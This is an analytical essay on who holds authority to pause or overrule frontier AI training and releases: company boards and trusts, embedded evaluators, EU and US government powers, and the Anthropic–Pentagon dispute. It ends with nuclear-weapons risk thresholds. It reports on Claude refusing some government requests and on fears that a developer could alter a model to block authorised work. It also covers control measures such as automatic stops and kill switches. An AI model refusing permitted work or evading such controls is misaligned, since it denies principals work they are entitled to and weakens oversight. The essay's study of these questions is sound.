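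OpenAI's board is above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. When Delaware's attorney general accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025, the terms confirmed that the committee could halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, but not on the company's board. The chief executive cannot cancel the committee's power to halt a release. But leadership does not need the committee's consent before it acts, so a model could be in use before any director had looked at the evidence.

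OpenAI's rules are strictest about release. They apply to every frontier model that the company plans to release, and to AI agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance. An ordinary pretraining run needs no approval from the Safety Advisory Group. If forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous during development, the company picks a point during training at which to apply the framework. Safeguards during training become compulsory only at the "Critical" threshold.

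OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains to regulators how the company meets Californian and European law, including how it reports serious incidents to the authorities. It gives a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks in the European Union, where that subsidiary provides the models. The same person still makes deployment decisions, since the document refers readers to the appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for the details. When OpenAI published the document in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

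OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations. Neither right is as strong as a carrier sailor's right to halt flight operations.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI reorganized its safety staff in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes an internal memo that put the safety department under Mia Glaese, whose role expanded to vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety engineers would have a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI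 says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Chen's argument has some merit, since NASA safety staff who stood outside the engineering work often learned of problems late. But the Navy's programmes made safety certification independent by ensuring that the people who certify safety do not work for the people who must deliver. Glaese is now responsible for both safety and delivery.

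On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack abilities in the then-unreleased Astra. It paused some of its work and, on 18 August, disclosed that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that most of the framework dates from 2023. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese told reporters that under the new practice, training runs had to meet the company's requirements and the staff running them had to wait for as long as that took. Naval engineers would recognise this practice. Glaese, a vice president, was evidently holding up work that other people wanted to do. She could do so with her superiors' support, but no published rule protects her if she loses it.

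It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the rewritten framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. Under that version, proposed changes go through the ordinary procedure, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides. The person bound by the rules can therefore rewrite them, subject to the board.

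In November OpenAI described new ways of stopping a model quickly. Its *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported two of these safeguards in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

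The automatic stop matters more for authority than the 35 seconds do because it happens without anyone's permission, whereas an order to stop requires someone with the authority and willingness to give it. A nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown system similarly acts without permission when an instrument reading passes a limit.

### Anthropic's founders, directors and trustees

The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave decisions about dangerous models to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer had to make sure the company followed the policy, which included approving training and release decisions. The two had to inform the board and the company's trustees before going ahead. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders, became the officer in October 2024, so the second approval came from a colleague of the chief executive with a large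 stake in the company.

Anthropic has since revised the policy, and its history shows that a company can weaken its own commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protection without having fully done so. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment and that the current policy did define the abilities that would require the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs. Anthropic had changed its rule openly enough that a careful reader could find the change, but it did not need agreement from anyone outside the company.

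The Long-Term Benefit Trust sets Anthropic apart. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. Under the original design, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of those directors would rise over time. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects against shareholders' profits.

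Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. The Trust now appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The Trust can also remove the directors it elects. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* To stop a release that Amodei wanted, trustees would have to persuade their directors to overrule him or replace them with directors who would. That could take weeks, and the trustees would first have to learn that there was a release to stop. The Trust receives regular safety briefings and can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, according to *The Filing*, an essay on the developer site DEV Community.

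The listing added a second source of control. The founders' new company, Founder LLC, holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast those votes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Amodei has one of the seven votes, and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair, has another, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the founders or choose most of the directors. This shields the founders from shareholders who want faster releases, but also from any who want slower ones.

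All seven founders, together with a majority of the shareholders who have voting rights, can also abolish the Trust. If the founders' own 50.1 per cent counts towards that majority, they would need nobody else. Roberto Tallarita, of Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back a model for more tests, founders and employees could join forces and neutralise the trustees. But one founder who sided with the trustees could block abolition, because all seven must consent.

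Employees who own shares have a financial reason to dislike a delay. Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, and Tallarita expects the share price to react to any cautious decision that hurts profits. Amodei pledged at the opening ceremony to take as long as safety required and to resist commercial and political pressure. He may well mean it, but the pledge gives nobody else the power to enforce it.

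Stavros Gadinis, of Berkeley's law school, says agreement between the trustees and founders helped Anthropic delay the wider release of Mythos. He adds that the company thought it was ahead of its rivals. The episode therefore shows the structure working when everyone in it wanted the same thing and the company thought it had time to delay, but it does not show what the Trust could do against Amodei's wishes.

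### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Google and has no trust or non-profit parent. Under its 2025 safety framework, the company submits its response to a dangerous capability to internal councils for approval. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, also reviews how the company carries out the framework. Since September 2025, the framework has required a safety case for some large-scale internal uses as well as for release. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai could stop a release, but he is also responsible for Google's sales and its position against rivals, so he is not an independent safety authority.

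Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a highly capable model. Under Meta's, a leadership team decides, and it can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta's chief executive and chairman, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of its shareholder votes, so nobody in the company can overrule him. In its 2025 framework, xAI planned to make named employees responsible for particular risks. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and Reuters notes that SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in its chief executive, Elon Musk.

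| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | Internal councils |
| Who can veto or reverse | The board and its safety committee | The board, whose majority the Trust elects | Google's management; Alphabet's board |
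| Who outside is told | The public, for major releases; authorities, for reportable incidents | The Trust; METR's team; the public, through risk reports | The public, through model reports; governments, if it finds a grave unmitigated risk |
| Training and internal use | Some internal agents; training at the Critical level | Both, under the 2024 policy | Some large-scale internal use |

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the companies' policies are strong at controlling releases within one organisation but weak at anything that depends on several. It credits them with firm promises to halt or withhold a model, named decision bodies and required paperwork. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and four days later OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work. Each company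 had judged itself by its own rules, and no common authority could say whether both were right.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board whose approval was supposed to come before a major release. None of the current frameworks offers such a board. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, but the board was meant to check them first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing search users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

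The test was small and caused no known harm. It is relevant here because a requirement for prior approval is the strongest kind of right to stop, and it failed in an early case where it mattered. The joint board had nothing like the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Microsoft already had the model, and no technical barrier prevented its engineers from connecting it to a search engine.

OpenAI's directors were slow to find out about the test. Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that one of them heard about it from an employee in a hallway while leaving a six-hour board meeting. Altman was at the meeting, but nobody had mentioned the test. Directors who depend on the chief executive for news of a breach cannot act on it until he or someone else tells them.

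### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it and had lost its confidence. The directors could do this because they sat on a non-profit's board and, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Altman had helped design that structure to protect the development of powerful AI from the wrong incentives.

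Altman was back at OpenAI five days after the board dismissed him. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capital firms. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many employees held equity whose value the dispute had put at risk. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, and the company began to assemble a new board.

It is only partly fair to describe this, as people often do, as a defeat of safety by money. The board was not trying to stop a particular model, and it explained so little that many employees had no reason to take its side. It might have kept more of their support if it had published evidence of a specific danger. The case does show that a legal right to overrule a chief executive has little force if the engineers, computers and money can all move with him to another company. Microsoft could offer the staff new jobs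 and had the chips they would need. A president who dismisses a general does not face this risk, because the general's troops cannot resign together and join a better-funded army.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried clients and investors at the time that the same thing could not happen there. The Trust works through elected directors and does not run the company, which makes a sudden dismissal by outsiders less likely but also makes the Trust slower to use in an emergency. Anthropic also faces the pressures of 2023, since its staff now hold far more equity than OpenAI's did.

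### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would work inside the company, check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the safety of both training methods and finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers.

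Six METR employees began working inside Anthropic the following month. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on similar risks. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. The exclusion of architecture is the most awkward, because a model's design can affect how easily people can monitor it. The company's reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, is that evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic added that it would generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a question required them.

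The team reports to METR and, through METR's publications, to the public. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thought a cut was justified, without revealing what was cut, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. According to Clubic, the team has accepted binding agreements in return for its access, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic also bars evaluators from owning part of the company or depending on it financially.

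Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval. OpenAI has promised an arrangement like METR's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

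These terms came out of a disagreement. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about cuts and limits on access. Anthropic eventually conceded a good deal. However, the companies still choose their own evaluators and may later decline to renew what they granted voluntarily.

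The rights Anthropic has described let METR see and publish information, but not delay a training run or block a release. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place examiners inside the largest banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners, unlike METR's team, work for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does.

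Publishing a finding can still have an effect, because trustees, directors, investors and legislators can act on it, though they can also ignore it. In November METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate, and NPR reported that researchers attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. METR's team has no more power to make managers act than the NASA engineers who wanted photographs of *Columbia*'s wing, although it can make its objections public.

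### A right to stop that does not depend on the chief executive

OpenAI has the clearest rule for overruling its chief executive. Its board can reverse a release even if Altman disagrees, and the chair of the responsible committee does not sit on the company's own board. But the committee reviews decisions after leadership has made them, and it relies largely on leadership's reports. Embedded evaluators who can speak directly to the committee would help it get independent information. Requiring the committee's consent before a release or a very large training run would give it a say before the decision is made.

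Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a limited check on its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees can change the majority of the board, and Amodei cannot abolish the Trust alone, but a trustee's objection would take a long time to stop a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer could do so more quickly. An officer who was not a founder, served a fixed term and could be removed only by the Trust would come close to the Navy's idea of a technical authority.

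Nothing Google DeepMind has published shows that anyone independent of its corporate hierarchy can overrule Hassabis. Its councils may restrain him, but they belong to that hierarchy, and the people above him also want a competitive product. Microsoft's directors can dismiss their chief executive, as directors can at most companies, but removing a person is too drastic a way to settle a dispute about one model. At Meta and xAI, nobody inside the company could stop Zuckerberg or Musk.

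## What authority do governments have over these decisions?

A government might be able to overrule a company's chief executive when nobody inside the company can. The power to stop lets officials forbid a training run or a release, or make a company withdraw a model that people already use. The power to inspect lets them demand documents, test a model or place their own staff in the company. The power to compel lets them make a company supply a model it would rather withhold, or supply it on terms it has refused. A nuclear state has little reason to separate these powers, because it owns the weapons. For AI, they are divided among different authorities in Europe and the United States.

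### Europe and the American states

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to stop a model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. These powers depend on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission has much less power over a training run in California. A company could also obey a withdrawal order in Europe and keep offering the model everywhere else.

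California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. The state can seek fines for violations, but no California official can block a model. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic backed both laws and a comparable Illinois bill, SB 315, because it thought the risks were not yet clear enough for more precise rules.

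Laws of this kind depend on companies describing themselves honestly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, give the state one document and follow another.

### An 18-day stop and a voluntary accord

US Commerce Department export controls made Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, two of the most capable American models, unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Such controls normally require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad or share it with foreigners. They govern who may receive a technology, but set no safety standard that a developer could meet to make its model available again.

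Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary, a former White House AI adviser and several business leaders. The government's own specialists at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their findings had little effect. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

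The US government can therefore stop a frontier model quickly, but it has no fixed limit like the one commanders in Iraq used to determine which air strikes needed higher approval.

The federal government's public policy relies much more on companies' consent. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as voluntary self-policing, and NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

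Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so the deadline is around the start of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government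 could respond better under its existing legal powers.

The force does not fit the definition of a safety authority, because Trump also gave it the job of keeping America ahead. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

The US government's strongest claim that it can compel companies rests on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require them to accept defence contracts and put those contracts before other work. It is less clear that the president could use the Act to make a company retrain a model or drop its terms of use.

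| | Stop a model | Inspect a company | Compel supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can ask for withdrawal from the EU market and fine a refusal | Can demand documents and access, and run evaluations | No |
| California; New York from January 2027 | No | Receive incident reports and published frameworks | No |
| US federal government | Through export controls | CAISI tests models by agreement | Possibly, under the Defense Production Act |

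### Anthropic and the Department of War

The government's power to compel AI developers came closest to being tested in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, as Thubron recounts in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. The company would not allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses".

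His officials also had practical complaints. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a version for national security work, Claude Gov, but kept both limits. A disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad then deepened the department's doubts.

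During the dispute the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and to name the company a "supply chain risk", a label more often associated with foreign adversaries. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was so necessary to national defence that Anthropic must supply it, and the second implied that Claude was too risky for the armed forces to use at all. Anthropic did not give way. Hegseth announced the label in February 2026, and the department made it formal in early March. Contractors then had to certify that they were not using Anthropic's models in military work.

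The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin considered a law that defines a supply chain risk as an adversary who might sabotage or subvert government systems. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August she found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". She wrote that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government.

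The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered a broader statute, which covers anyone able to deny or disrupt the operation of a technology. In the spring it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, describing the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent work the department considered necessary and authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the statute's definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think Congress meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement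 of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Washington judges said they did not disagree with the conclusions in the California case, and the two rulings are compatible because the statutes address different questions. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in the department's work. The September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The company said it was considering a further appeal.

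### May a supplier limit a lawful order?

The Pentagon's argument holds even if Anthropic means well. A commander who plans an operation around a model has to know that it will work when needed, for the same reason that Strategic Command tests whether missile crews will carry out a valid order. Congress, the courts and military lawyers settle which orders are lawful, and they answer to the public in ways that a company's managers do not. If every supplier could add its own conditions, the armed forces' options would depend on the moral judgments of dozens of private boards. Anthropic also trains some of its restrictions into the model, beyond what a contract clause would do, so an officer may first discover one during an operation.

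Anthropic argues that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. As the developer of such models, it is well placed to know this, and a lawful order to use them this way would not make them more reliable. Naval Reactors similarly limits what a submarine's crew may do with the reactor, and few officers would regard those limits as disobedience. However, Anthropic set its limits alone, while Naval Reactors is part of the government and answers to it.

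Anthropic's limit on surveillance is harder to defend in this way. A model might sift through the messages of millions of Americans very competently, but whether it should is a question about rights, and an AI company knows no more about those than a court does. Anthropic therefore has to rely on the simpler claim that a firm may decline work it thinks is wrong and let the customer go elsewhere. The September ruling leaves Anthropic free to refuse but makes refusing expensive. An order under the Defense Production Act would remove that freedom if the courts allowed it.

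### Nationalisation and gradual control

If the state owned the leading models, it would not have to argue with suppliers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. He thought this could happen without outright seizure, with the companies working for the government much as Lockheed and Boeing do.

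Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in the same year that government control was more likely to arrive gradually. Under what they called "soft nationalisation", the companies stay in private hands while the government increases its control over them through security rules, contracts and oversight. The export controls of June 2026 and the voluntary accord of September look more like this than like a new Manhattan Project.

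Public ownership would bring military protection for model weights and a single chain of command, but it would not by itself give safety engineers the right to stop work. The American government owned its hydrogen bombs, yet Sandia's managers had no authority to withdraw the less safe ones. A single government agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

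In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails mandatory safety tests. His essay compared AI models with aircraft (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Anthropic published a detailed framework alongside the essay. According to The Decoder, the framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish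 a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law built on five principles. Companies would assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they began to train it or use it internally, as well as at release. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber and national security dangers and for loss of control. Diario TI reports that regulators could then block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's own rules mostly do not cover training and internal use. Every frontier developer would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

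The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Companies could still use AI to help their researchers, but they would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has tried a 14-day version on itself. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei writes the waiting period "would function as a control rod".

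A 60-day wait for each generation of models would allow a company at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four, even if training took no time. Neither wait would limit how much each generation improved on the last. Operators slow a nuclear reactor by pushing neutron-absorbing control rods into its core, and they can push the rods in further as soon as their instruments show the reaction speeding up. A fixed wait does not adjust to events, so it works like control rods only if an agency watches closely and is willing to extend it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks the proposed periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

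Amodei's last principle would cover the overall pace of development. Regulators would block the "training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap computing power (quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He gives no values for the thresholds and would let a qualified agency set them. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they had obeyed it.

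### Power, capture and expertise

In a reply carried by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator becomes the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it off. The events of 2026 give this worry some support. A federal judge found that one department had used its powers to punish a company for being a critic, and the June export controls applied to the same company. A statute could reduce the danger by stating the grounds for a stop, requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal, but these safeguards would not protect anyone from an improvised order.

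Le Pogam also expects that if only rich companies can afford to follow the rules, those companies will end up writing them. His concern about who writes the rules is stronger than his concern about cost, because Anthropic's size limits would exempt most start-ups. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but notes that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock thinks the company's explanation is that the bill was a mistake, and he does not believe it. He predicts that Anthropic will continue to oppose strong safety laws, and he invites the company to prove him wrong by backing one.

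Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that case-by-case approval can work, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may later pose. They think companies could carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, giving the decision to the state would not make it better informed.

Transformer says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to them. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has almost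 six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

### The votes in Congress

November's elections gave Democrats at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks winning that many Republican votes will be hard without weakening a bill until it is of little use.

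He sees better prospects for narrower measures, some of which Congress could attach to bills it has to pass anyway. Both parties dislike the idea of China stealing model weights, and there may be enough votes to protect whistleblowers, make companies report incidents to Congress and require "kill switches". A law on kill switches would have to name the official entitled to use one.

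## How sure must one be before a nuclear weapon is tested, armed or fired?

An official with the power to stop a dangerous project still has to judge how much doubt justifies stopping it. Physicists working on the atomic bomb faced this problem in the summer of 1942, three years before they had a bomb to test. At a meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

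J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Compton drove him to a lake to talk in secret, and how the worry extended to hydrogen in the oceans. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked on the physics. According to a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe came back an hour later and said "rubbish".

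### Whether the air could burn

The publicly available calculation is in LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first nuclear test, although Bethe recalled that Konopinski had settled the question before the test.

A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. The gain would come from pairs of nitrogen nuclei fusing. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. These X-rays pass through the air and carry their energy away. The three physicists compared the two rates at each temperature and called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". The reaction could sustain itself only if this factor fell below 1.

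Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that each reaction released as much energy as the most worrying one they had identified. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it fell that low only above 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, put the temperature a bomb produces in air at a few million degrees.

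The heated region also had to be large, about 57 metres in radius, because fast particles would escape from a smaller ball of air and take their energy with them. Heating that much air to the dangerous temperature would take more than a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. LA-602 estimates that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air.

A safety factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin by itself, so most of the reassurance comes from the dangerous temperature being far out of reach. The physicists concluded it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they saw a remote possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

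That support came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the young physicists who did the work were not told directly why anyone wanted the data. The physicists found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. By then the United States had exploded several bombs in the air and one under water.

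### Compton's three in a million

The best-known confidence threshold in this story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account. Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth were more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. (The physicist Max Tegmark has since named a proposed measure of AI risk after Compton.)

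There are good reasons to doubt Buck's figure of three in a million. LA-602 gives only a ratio of energies, with no way to convert a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability. Compton's 1956 memoir states the condition in words, saying that nobody should make the bombs without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In a 1991 interview, published in full in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe added that Compton had never seen the calculations. The figure has also changed in retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's.

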